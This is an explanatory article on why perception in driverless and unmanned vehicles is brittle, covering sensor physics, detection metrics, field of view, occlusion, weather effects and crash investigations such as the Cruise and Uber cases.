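# Brittleness of machine perception in unmanned vehicles

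## How an unmanned vehicle perceives, and what brittleness means

An unmanned vehicle is a car, aircraft, vessel or ground robot that travels with no one on board controlling it. Its perception system consists of sensors and software that turns their measurements into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. The vehicle steers and brakes according to that list. The system is brittle if it performs much worse when conditions differ modestly from those it was designed and trained for. For example, snow on a lane line or a branch across a road sign may be enough to cause a large drop in performance.

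Most of the published research concerns cars, and driver-assistance and driverless cars share the technology. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver supervises it, whereas a driverless system performs the whole driving task. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard on the subject, sets out six levels. Levels 1 and 2 are assistance. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole task while it is engaged, although at Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that every car on sale in the United States still needs the driver's full attention. The driverless cars on public streets belong to fleets such as Waymo's. Under the SAE standard, a person using driver assistance is still the driver even if they stop watching the road. They are supposed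 to notice if the system misses a pedestrian, but in a driverless car nobody on board will catch that error.

### The sensors

A camera focuses light through a lens and a colour filter onto an image sensor, and a processor converts the readings into a picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) ranks cameras as the richest source of information for identifying objects. But cameras measure distance poorly, and glare and darkness spoil the picture.

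Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that returns after *t* seconds has covered the distance twice, so the range is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds. The output is a cloud of points, accurate in three dimensions but sparse at long range. Rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses.

Radar does the same job with radio waves, typically at 77–79 gigahertz, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. It works in the dark and in most weather. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensor designs, lists coarse angular detail and "ghost" objects among radar's main limits.

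Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound at 20–40 kilohertz. Their range is only one to five metres, according to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, so carmakers use them mainly for parking.

### From the kerb to the brake

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the classic modular design of a driverless car into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each module takes the output of the one before it and produces a smaller output.

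Sensing produces a frame, a snapshot of everything the sensors measured at about the same moment. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data recorded with five lidars and five cameras. It reports an average of 177,000 lidar points per frame and image sizes that add up to about 11 million pixels. The pedestrian accounts for a tiny share of this data. The frame is already missing whatever was behind a parked van, out of range, or between two laser beams.

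Perception begins with a detector, a model that finds objects and gives each a location, a label and a confidence score. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines the stages of two well-known camera detectors to find where they miss objects. A network first computes visual features from the pixels. The detector then evaluates candidate boxes, about 1,000 for a small image in one design and more than 163,000 in the other. It adjusts the edges of each box and scores the contents against a fixed list of classes, plus "background". Boxes that score above a threshold become detections. Where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, the detector keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest.

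The detector can miss a pedestrian at almost any stage. It may propose no candidate box around the person, or the adjustment may push a good box off target. The classifier may assign the wrong class or score the person as background. The deletion step may also remove a well-placed box because a badly placed one scored higher. Newer detectors of the DETR family have no deletion step, but they must still find, place and label the object. Miller and colleagues found that the causes of misses in standard benchmark photographs did not reliably match those in pictures taken by robots, which is a reason for caution about any detector tested only on benchmarks.

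A miss of this sort is a false negative, meaning that an object is present but no detection matches it. A false positive is a detection that matches no object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST, 2026) connects false positives with phantom braking and false negatives with failure to react to a real hazard. By convention, a detection usually counts as a match if its label is right and the overlap between the two boxes, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. A pedestrian's box is narrow, and a sideways shift of more than a third of its width fails that test. The benchmark then records both a false negative and a false positive, although a car might well have braked correctly.

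Average precision, the standard score for detectors, combines the two errors. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, TP/(TP + FN). Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A lower confidence threshold tends to raise recall at the expense of precision, and average precision is the area under the curve that this trade-off traces:

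AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*,

where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. (Sun and colleagues multiply by 100, and use the best precision available at that recall or higher.) The score is convenient for ranking detectors and less so for judging vehicles. A vehicle runs at one threshold, not all of them, and average precision gives a pedestrian directly ahead no more weight than one 60 metres off to the side.

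Next the software links detections across frames into a track, which it uses to estimate an object's speed and path. A single camera image or lidar scan shows where a pedestrian is but not how fast they are moving. At ten frames a second, a 10-centimetre error in position between two successive frames looks like movement at one metre per second, close to walking pace. Trackers therefore combine many frames, which adds some delay, and they must also determine whether successive detections are of the same person.

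The prediction module uses the tracks to forecast where each object will be over the next several seconds. The forecast depends a good deal on the object's label, because people, bicycles and cars move differently. The planning module picks a path that avoids the forecast positions, and the control module converts that path into steering, throttle and braking.

The time available for all this depends on the car's stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues give the distance for a comfortable stop, in metres, as *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*), where *s* is speed in kilometres per hour, *r* is reaction time in seconds and *f* is road friction. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the car has about one second to spare on the dry road, but on the wet road it is already too close to stop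 comfortably, even with a perfect detector.

### What the list of objects leaves out

Perception reduces raw sensor data to a short list of labelled objects. The Waymo dataset has 12 million lidar boxes across 230,000 frames, or about 52 objects per frame. Each object has seven numbers for position, size and heading, an identity number, and one of four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or sign). Fewer than 500 values therefore represent 11 million pixels and 177,000 lidar points. Human annotators drew the boxes, so they show what a detector is trained to produce rather than what it achieves.

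Some simplification of the scene is unavoidable, and it lets engineers inspect a list of objects and trace a fault to one module. But a child watching a ball and an adult looking at a phone both become a "pedestrian" with speed zero. Kapse points out more generally that a box and a class label omit scene context that later decisions could use. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) reports that modules often exchange only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and that nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors accumulating from stage to stage.

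Uncertainty gets lost as well as detail. Suppose the classifier gives the figure at the kerb a probability of 0.55 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) observes that most prediction methods keep only the most likely class, so they would treat the figure as a pedestrian and ignore the substantial chance that it is a cyclist. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) describes methods that likewise drop the uncertainty in positions and speeds, and whose forecasts are frequently overconfident as a result.

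There is some evidence that this harms driving. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) connected two nearly identical prediction models to the same planner and ran them in simulated traffic. Only one model was designed to use class probabilities. When the planner looked eight seconds ahead, that model scored 0.79 overall for driving, against 0.55 for the other. This evidence is indirect, because the simulated scenes contained no class probabilities, so the better model's advantage must have come from its training on data that did. A simple rule that assumes everything keeps its present speed scored 0.72, well above the model that ignored class probabilities, which suggests that a sophisticated forecast with its uncertainty wrong can be worse than a naive one.

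Uncertainty also enters before any vehicle moves, when people define the labels. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about whether someone on the kerb is within the road, and a model trained on both sets of labels gets conflicting examples. Vague concepts and inconsistent labelling are two of the seven sources of uncertainty the paper identifies. The others are situations missing from the training data, scenes that hide the object, sensor limits, doubt about what the model has learned, and differences between training and operation.

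Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a founder of the company Perceptive Automata, takes the complaint further, arguing that training on labels confines a system to questions with one correct answer, while human drivers constantly act on impressions about which observers would disagree. Observers would surely disagree, for example, about whether the person at the kerb is about to step out.

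Newer designs ease the bottleneck. An end-to-end system trains the whole chain together, from sensor data to driving commands, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with one. According to Kapse, engineers find it hard to trace the cause of a bad decision in such a system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the perception component passes on both labelled objects and embeddings, long lists of numbers in which a network encodes features that no label names. A separate layer of software checks each planned path before the car follows it. The modular chain no longer exactly describes the leading systems, but it is still the clearest way to locate a failure.

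### Cummings's argument

Cummings (2017) called data-driven algorithms "inherently brittle" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. She wrote that they cannot generalise and that they consider only the measurable variables designers identified early on. Such an algorithm, she argued, is not guaranteed to recognise a new pattern, or even a scenario slightly different from a familiar one. Cummings (2021) wrote in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions".

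Cummings draws her explanation from cognitive science. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory input, while top-down reasoning uses expectation and experience, which lets people fill gaps. A driver can infer where a lane line runs under snow, or recognize a stop sign half hidden by leaves and stop. Cummings also uses the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three discs, each with a slice missing, and three V shapes between them. Most people see two overlapping triangles in it, although one has no outline. In her account, machine learning has only the bottom-up half, so it finds only the discs and the Vs.

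She therefore argued that learned perception should do well where uncertainty is low, as in keeping between clear lane markings on a sunny day, and badly where a situation calls for judgement. She called collecting more examples of half-hidden signs "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because some condition will always be missing from the data and each new type of sensor needs its own data. She did not expect combining learned models with hand-written rules to solve the problem either. She concluded that such systems should not operate in safety-critical settings without significant human oversight.

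This is best read as a hypothesis. Experiments can measure its descriptive claim, that modest changes cause large losses. Its causal claim, that systems fail because they lack a faculty people have, is harder to establish. A system might instead fail in snow because its training data lacked snowy scenes or because its camera recorded too little contrast. Her examples do not settle the matter. She cites newspaper reports, not measurements, for the snow and the hidden sign. She also cites a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that failed to back away from a slowly reversing truck in 2017, but that shuttle was unable to reverse, so it would have failed even if its software had correctly inferred the truck driver's intentions.

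Both papers predate current models. By December 2025, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, which her practical conclusion would have ruled out. Its system now uses a model trained on general knowledge of the world to interpret rare scenes, though whether such models supply the missing context is a separate question. But Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the best systems still show "signs of brittleness" on unusual roads.

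### Four ways to lose a pedestrian

"The car failed to see the pedestrian" can describe four different failures, and they call for different remedies.

A person may be out of view because a van is in the way or no sensor covers that angle at that distance, and improving the classifier will not help. The person may also be in view, but with fog washing out the image or rain scattering the laser pulses, leaving too little usable data. In other cases the data are good but the software mislabels the person, for example as a post, and so predicts that the person will stay still.

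The label may also be unstable, right in one frame and different in the next, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Average precision can miss this instability because it scores each frame separately. But a vehicle acts over many frames, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a sudden drop in confidence could cause the decision software to release the brakes partway through a stop.

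## Field of view: how far, how wide and how finely sensors see

A vehicle can miss a pedestrian before any software runs, because the person is out of view or because a sensor's resolution is so coarse that the person fills only a few pixels. A sensor's field of view is the range of angles it covers at one moment. For a given number of pixels or laser beams, a wider field of view means less detail.

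### Width against detail

A camera spreads a fixed number of pixels over its field of view. The number that fall across an object is

pixels on object = image width in pixels × object's angle ÷ field of view.

A person 0.5 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres fills an angle of 0.5/100 radians, or 0.29°. If the image is 3,840 pixels wide and the lens has a 120° view, the person is about 9 pixels wide. With a 30° lens on the same camera, the person is about 37 pixels wide. But the 30° lens misses everything more than 15° to either side, so at 10 metres it misses anyone standing more than 2.7 metres from the centre line.

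The formula assumes that every pixel covers the same angle. A lens that keeps straight lines straight stretches the edges of a wide picture and leaves fewer pixels for the middle. With such a lens and a 120° view, the person straight ahead would get only five or six pixels.

Better image sensors ease the trade-off. Waymo (2026) uses 17-megapixel cameras on its latest robotaxis and reports that it needs fewer of them than it would with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors. The gain is smaller than the megapixel count suggests, because the extra pixels are spread over both the width and height of the image. A 17-megapixel image has only about 46% more pixels across than an 8-megapixel image of the same shape.

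Lidar has the same problem, but with fewer samples. Beams 0.2° apart are 0.35 metres apart at 100 metres, so only one or two hit a person across their width. With the same vertical spacing, four or five rows hit a person 1.7 metres tall, giving ten points at most. At 50 metres, the number of points roughly quadruples.

### Speed sets the distance that matters

A vehicle must recognise an obstacle from beyond its stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and 90 metres from 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), so a 50% increase in speed roughly doubles the distance.

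The US National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) offers a rule of thumb that an obstacle 10 pixels high can be reliably detected. The rule comes from experiments with stereo cameras, which judge depth by comparing two views. In one test, researchers detected a 30-centimetre obstacle at 8 metres with a probability of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.03. The council thought lidar probably needed about 5 samples. It called these numbers sufficient rather than necessary, and modern detectors may need fewer.

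A box 30 centimetres high lying in the road spans 10 pixels at 55 metres in the 120° camera's image and at 220 metres in the 30° camera's. Under these assumptions, the wide camera is therefore adequate only up to about 23 metres per second, or 51 miles per hour. The council independently reached a similar conclusion, writing that a vehicle at highway speed would have to detect an object of about this size more than 100 metres away, and that no sensor available in 2002 could do so reliably.

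Even for a stationary box on an empty road, a camera's detection range depends on the box's colour as well as on the number of pixels. The council describes a night experiment in which stereo cameras found a white obstacle 14 centimetres tall at about 100 metres with the headlights on high beam, but a black one of similar size only at 60 metres.

### The army's problem: small rocks and ditches

The council was advising the US Army on vehicles that would drive themselves across open country, where the difficulty is worse because faster vehicles must also avoid smaller obstacles. AFCEA's *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*, an article based on an interview with Clinton Kelly, an engineer who worked on the study, gives figures for a Humvee. At 5 to 10 miles per hour, it needs up to 25 feet (8 metres) to stop and must avoid objects as small as 12 inches (30 centimetres) across. At 20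 miles per hour, it needs 60 feet (18 metres) and must avoid objects as small as 6 inches (15 centimetres). At 40 miles per hour, it needs 110 feet (34 metres) and must avoid objects as small as 4 inches (10 centimetres).

From these figures, the angle an object fills shrinks from 2.3° at 10 miles per hour to 0.17° at 40, because the object is both smaller and farther away, so four times the speed requires about thirteen times the resolution. To put 10 pixels across the 4-inch rock, a camera 640 pixels wide, which was standard at the time, could have a view of only 11°. A 3,840-pixel camera could cover 67°, which is still too narrow for a vehicle that may turn sharply in either direction. Kelly concluded that "if you cannot look very far ahead, then you must limit your speed".

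The lidar beams on the army's experimental vehicles of that period were about half a degree apart and could not reliably image the ground more than 20 metres ahead. At that distance the gap between beams was 18 centimetres, so under the five-sample rule the smallest obstacle the lidar could reliably detect was 90 centimetres high. The National Research Council judged that in unknown terrain even 20 kilometres per hour would be very risky, because the vehicle could not detect a damaging obstacle in time to stop. Members of the study committee also watched one vehicle get trapped in a cul-de-sac and attributed this to its narrow field of view.

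Ditches are harder to detect than rocks, and adding pixels helps less with them. A rock sticks up, but a vehicle can recognise a ditch only by seeing some of its far wall over the near edge. A sensor at height *h* sees about *hw*/*d* of the far wall of a ditch of width *w* at distance *d*. If the sensor is 2 metres up and the ditch is 1 metre wide, 20 centimetres of wall are visible at 10 metres but only 10 centimetres at 20 metres. The wall is also twice as far away at 20 metres, so the angle it fills drops to roughly a quarter.

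This agrees with the experiments. The council reported that vehicles with a sensor about 2 metres high and pixels 0.14° apart could not reliably detect open ditches beyond 10 to 15 metres. By the formula above, a one-metre ditch would cover about 7 pixels at 10 metres and 2 at 20. According to AFCEA, a sensor two feet above the ground will not detect a hole in time, and Kelly recommended mounting it at least five feet up. But armies want low vehicles, which are harder to hit. The council suggested masts, or pictures from an aircraft overhead.

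For the general conflict between width and detail, it recommended "active vision", in which wide, coarse sensors scan the surroundings for places that deserve a closer look, and a narrow, movable sensor then turns towards them. Human eyes work similarly, with fine detail only at the centre of gaze. The weak point is choosing where to look, since the narrow sensor adds nothing if the wide sensors picked up no sign of an object.

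### Many sensors instead of one

Road vehicles mostly solve the problem with fixed sensors that have different views. One example is the car that Uber was testing in Tempe in 2018, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in detail after the fatal crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each of the car's radars alternated between a narrow scan, which covered 20° out to 180 metres, and a wide scan, which covered 90° out to 65 metres. At 10 metres from the radar, the narrow scan is only 3.5 metres across, about one traffic lane, so the car needed the wide scan to detect someone nearby at the kerb.

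Waymo (2024) lists the sensors of its sixth-generation system, which began driving without a human in 2026.

| | Uber test car, 2018 | Waymo, sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 10, some narrow, some wide, some for close range | 13 |
| Lidars | 1 on the roof, covering 360° to over 100 m | 4, including short-range units |
| Radars | 8, each with a narrow and a wide scan | 6 |
| Longest stated range | 180 m (radar) | 500 m |

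More sensors are not necessarily better. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and Waymo says the smaller new set performs better. The 500-metre range is hard to interpret because Waymo does not say what size of object it applies to. A person at that distance is 0.06° wide, and a camera about 5,000 pixels wide would need a field of view no wider than 29° to put 10 pixels across them.

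In the Tempe crash, the Uber car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away. That is more than twice the stopping distance worked out above, so the radar's range was sufficient. The car also had close-range cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 metres, but neither set was in use at the time. They would have made no difference at that speed, but they show that a list of a car's sensors can overstate what the software receives.

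### Hidden areas

Higher resolution does not help a sensor see past a solid object, a problem engineers call occlusion. The geometry is that of the ditch turned on its side. Suppose a car passes a parked van with its sensor 2 metres from the van's side. A child is standing 1 metre beyond the far end of the van and half a metre in from the line of that side, about to step out. The sensor can see the child only once it is 4 metres short of the van's far corner, and so 5 metres short of the child. With the braking assumed earlier, a car can stop in 5 metres only if it is going 12 miles per hour or less. The car can slow down before it reaches the van, move further out, or carry a sensor nearer its front corner.

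Dirt on a sensor also hides objects, and it moves with the car. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, a modified version of a widely used set of driving recordings from a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. They added dirt, water, scratches and translucent soiling to the camera images. They also wrote programs that disable a radar, thin out its points or shift them at random. Other programs remove lidar points at random or across a whole sector, and removing a whole sector is useful for testing sensor fusion.

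They then ran three existing models on the altered data. One marks the ground that vehicles occupy, and its overlap score fell from 47.4 to 34.3 out of 100, a relative loss of 28%. Another maps the layout of the road and fell from 70.9 to 60.1 (15%), while the average precision of an object detector fell from 56.6 to 48.6 (14%). The models did different jobs, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The results are also not broken down by kind of blockage, so they don't show whether dirt or water is the greater danger.

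The blockages also vary widely in severity. On a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, the translucent soiling lowered the score by 0.07 and the heaviest dirt by 0.88. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic blockages only approximate real ones. Their results show that models trained on clean views perform worse when part of the view is missing, but not how often that happens on the road.

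The obvious remedy is to clean the lens. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* mentions wipers and nozzles, and the company says it can change the cleaning equipment for colder climates. When a camera's view is still limited, Waymo relies on lidar and radar.

A car's own body also blocks its sensors. The bonnet and doors hide a strip of ground all round the car from a roof-mounted sensor, which cannot see the underside either. Waymo places short-range lidars around its cars to measure distances to nearby people and opening doors. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a serious failure in this blind zone.

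### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. She passed through the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the events and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis found no fault in the car's hardware and no software malfunction that could have contributed.

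The car detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and it tracked her correctly until shortly after the Nissan struck her. After that it classified her correctly only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. A quarter of a second before the impact, the software had registered only that something occupied the road ahead, and the car began to brake and steer in response, but it still hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

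Whether the car could have avoided her is disputed, though less than it seems. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it could have stopped in time if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent's calculation supports this, but the last moment for a braking command was 0.78 seconds before impact, exactly when she landed in the lane, 6.5 metres ahead. That left no time to recognise her. With the half-second delay used earlier, a car at that speed needs almost 10 metres to stop. Koopman's stronger point concerns prediction rather than field of view, because in the seconds before she landed there, the car had a clear view of her standing in the Nissan's path and did not slow down.

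What happened next did depend on the field of view. The woman was now lying against the front of the car, largely hidden from the lidars that the collision software relied on. Only one leg, bent upwards and out towards the next lane, was in their view. To work out where the car had been hit, the software looked up the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact. The track it found wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front, so the software recorded a side collision.

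That mattered because Cruise had programmed a milder response to side collisions. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, it was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better place to stop. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved forward about 6 metres, reaching 7.7 miles per hour and dragging the woman along the road. It stopped only because her body interfered with the wheels, making one rear wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

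A blind spot does not fully explain the failure. Another sensor, a wide-angle camera on the left side, showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so the car made no use of this partial view.

The car could also have used what it had sensed moments earlier. Koopman says it in effect forgot a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. He argues that the car should have stayed where it was until a remote operator had assessed the situation. This seems right, and it does not depend on better sensors. If a person was in front of the bumper a second ago, the car has just hit something, and no sensor now shows the person anywhere else, the person is most likely under the car. Exponent similarly wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been an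 impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### Estimating the field of view while driving

A list of detected objects does not distinguish an empty place from one that no sensor can observe. To tell them apart, a vehicle needs a running estimate of its own field of view. The range on a data sheet is not enough, because every passing lorry changes what the sensors can see.

Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, adapted two methods from computer graphics. Both start from lidar points plotted on a flat map viewed from above. Ray tracing finds the furthest point in each direction and treats everything up to it as visible. The concave hull method draws a close-fitting outline around all the points and treats everything inside it as visible.

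Both methods are vulnerable because they treat every point as real. If an attacker fires laser pulses at the lidar and creates a false point behind a wall, ray tracing will extend the visible area through the wall, and the hull will stretch to enclose the point. With only 100 to 150 false points, precision (here the share of the area marked visible that really is visible) fell by 18% to 60%. Overestimating the visible area is the dangerous error, because the car will then treat the absence of detections in a hidden area as evidence that nobody is there.

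Their alternative is a neural network that learns what real fields of view look like. It divides the map into cells and estimates the probability that each is visible. The researchers trained it on recordings from a driving simulator, real cars and a small indoor robot, with and without false points. The whole process ran more than 50 times a second, fast enough to use on the road.

On clean data, a network trained only in the simulator reached a precision of 0.91 on the real cars' recordings, against 0.92 for one trained on those recordings. Its recall, the share of the truly visible area that it marked as visible, was 0.80 against 0.84. Transfer worked less well for a network trained on the indoor robot's data, including false points, which had a precision of 0.97 on attacked recordings from the cars but a recall of only 0.55. It was rarely wrong about what it marked as visible, but it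 missed nearly half of the area the lidar could observe. Missing visible area is safer than marking hidden area as visible, although a car that acted on this output would often slow down unnecessarily.

The network's outputs can also indicate when to distrust it. Hallyburton and colleagues ran the network several times on the same data, with random parts of it switched off, and measured how much the outputs differed. They varied much more when a network trained only on clean data was given data with false points. This variation could serve as a warning that the network's map was wrong.

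The researchers produced the "correct" answers by running field-of-view algorithms on clean recordings, so these scores measure agreement with those algorithms, not with an independent survey of what was visible. A precision of 0.91 means that 9% of the area marked visible was hidden, and the average does not distinguish errors in a distant field from errors just behind a parked van. The coarsest maps they tried had cells about 2.5 metres wide, large enough to contain a person. The map is also flat and marks each cell as either visible or not, so it cannot record that the lidar would detect an adult's head above a parked car but miss a child standing in the same place.

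## Noise and signal loss in cameras, lidar and radar

A person in full view of a sensor can barely register in its data. Their signal may be too weak to stand out from the noise, or fog in front of them may return a stronger signal. Cameras depend on available light, while lidar and radar send out their own signals and record the echoes, so darkness and bad weather affect them differently.

### Cameras in low light and glare

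Each pixel of a camera counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies between exposures by about √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR = *N*/√*N* = √*N*.

When a pixel collects 10,000 photons, the noise is 1% of the signal, and with 100 photons it is 10%. A coat 5% darker than the hedge behind it stands out clearly from 1% noise, but in 10% noise no single pixel reliably shows the difference. Averaging 100 neighbouring pixels brings the noise back down to 1% but blurs detail. Amplifying the picture does not help, because it brightens the noise as much as the signal.

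A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a set of driving clips with simulated camera faults, uses a shutter time of 1/40 of a second at night. In that time, a car turning at 30° per second rotates by 0.75°. On a 3,840-pixel camera with a 120° view, this smears each point over 24 pixels, which is more than the width of a person 50 metres away (18 pixels). A shutter four times as fast would cut the blur to 6 pixels, but it would collect a quarter of the photons and so halve the signal-to-noise ratio.

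Too much light is also a problem, because a pixel can count only a limited number of photons before it saturates. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record in one picture. Suppose a car is nearing the end of a tunnel, the daylight outside is 1,000 times as bright as the tunnel wall, and a pixel saturates at 10,000 photons. If the exposure keeps the daylight just below saturation, the wall yields 10 photons per pixel and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3. If the exposure suits the wall, everything outside turns a uniform white. Many cameras therefore combine a short and a long exposure, although a moving object may be in a slightly different place in each.

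Light from a low sun or oncoming headlights also scatters inside the lens and spreads over the dark parts of the picture. Software can subtract the average brightness of this stray light but not its photon noise.

### Fog and contrast

Fog weakens the light coming from an object and scatters daylight into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the scene. The contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance:

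*C* = *C*₀e^(−*βd*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air, *d* is the distance and *β* measures the density of the fog. If *β* is 0.02 per metre, 37% of the contrast remains at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres.

Weather reports express the same thing as a visibility distance. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, defines this as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3/*β*, or 150 metres in this example. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* uses 2%, which gives 3.912/*β*, or 196 metres for the same fog. Visibility figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

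Software can increase the contrast of a foggy picture, but it also amplifies the noise. An object with 30% contrast in clear air has only 4% contrast at 100 metres in this fog. That may be enough in daylight, when each pixel collects thousands of photons, but it is well below the 10% noise of the dim picture described above.

### Water on the window

Rain affects a camera mostly through the drops that settle on it. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports on an outdoor test site run by the UK's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, where radars, lidars and cameras were aimed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away for about two years. Visibility was below 1,000 metres for 206 hours (roughly 1% of the time), and rain fell for 1,062 hours (roughly 6%).

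On one October day, the camera's pictures became less sharp as rain grew heavier during a downpour that peaked at 112 millimetres per hour. Later that day, rain of less than 7 millimetres per hour had no effect for the first half hour. Then drops formed on the window of the camera's housing, and at times the pictures were less sharp than during the downpour. The measurements probably understate the harm, because the researchers left out pictures in which drops hid the target.

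All three sensor types also took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, most likely because their windows and the targets were still wet. This complicates any rule that allows a vehicle to operate only below a certain rainfall rate. Even with five rain instruments on site, the uncertainty in the one-minute rainfall rate reached about 20 millimetres per hour. Smith and colleagues conclude that weather limits are not enough, and that the vehicle must also assess the state of its sensors.

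### How lidar loses an echo

Daylight reflected from a pedestrian crosses the fog once on its way to a camera, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice. The power that returns from an object at distance *R* is proportional to

e^(−2*αR*)/*R*²,

where *α* is the fraction of light that the fog removes per metre. The *R*² appears because the reflected light spreads out and the sensor catches a smaller share of it from farther away. In clear air, doubling the distance from 50 to 100 metres leaves 25% of the signal. With *α* at 0.02 per metre, it leaves 3.4%.

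A lidar that can just detect a dark object at 200 metres in clear air would detect it at only about 60 metres in this fog. Ten times the laser power would extend the range to about 630 metres in clear air, but only to 95 metres in the fog. Eye-safety rules also limit laser power.

The formula also assumes that the fog is uniform and ignores the light it scatters back to the sensor. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses a fuller equation that adds up the light returning from every distance along the beam, including this backscatter. Under the 1/*R*² rule, droplets 5 metres away return an echo a hundred times stronger than an equally reflective target at 50 metres, before counting any loss in the fog.

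Most lidars turn returning light into points by picking out the strongest peaks. In the simulation behind *FogDrive*, if the object's echo is stronger than the fog's, the point stays in place but becomes dimmer. If the fog's echo is stronger, a false point close to the car replaces the real one. Fog can therefore hide a distant pedestrian and create a false obstacle nearby in the same measurement.

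*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) found that false points appear mainly in the direction of open space, where no nearby surface returns a stronger echo. In a simulated road junction with 50 metres of visibility, they formed a semicircle near the car. Their brightness fades faster in denser fog, and *Reading the Fog* describes software that estimates fog density from false points within 3 metres of the sensor.

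Snow, spray and dust also produce echoes. Snowflakes and large raindrops tend to appear as isolated points, which software can often filter out. Spray behind a lorry is harder to remove because it forms a dense cloud that moves with the lorry, much as a real object would.

### Lidar tests in fog

The best-known measurements come from a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. The chamber is 30 metres long and can produce fog with droplets averaging either 2 or 6 micrometres across, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter used it to test four car lidars made by Velodyne and Ibeo for *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019; first presented in 2018). A person carried a half-metre square panel away from the sensors until the last lidar point on it disappeared.

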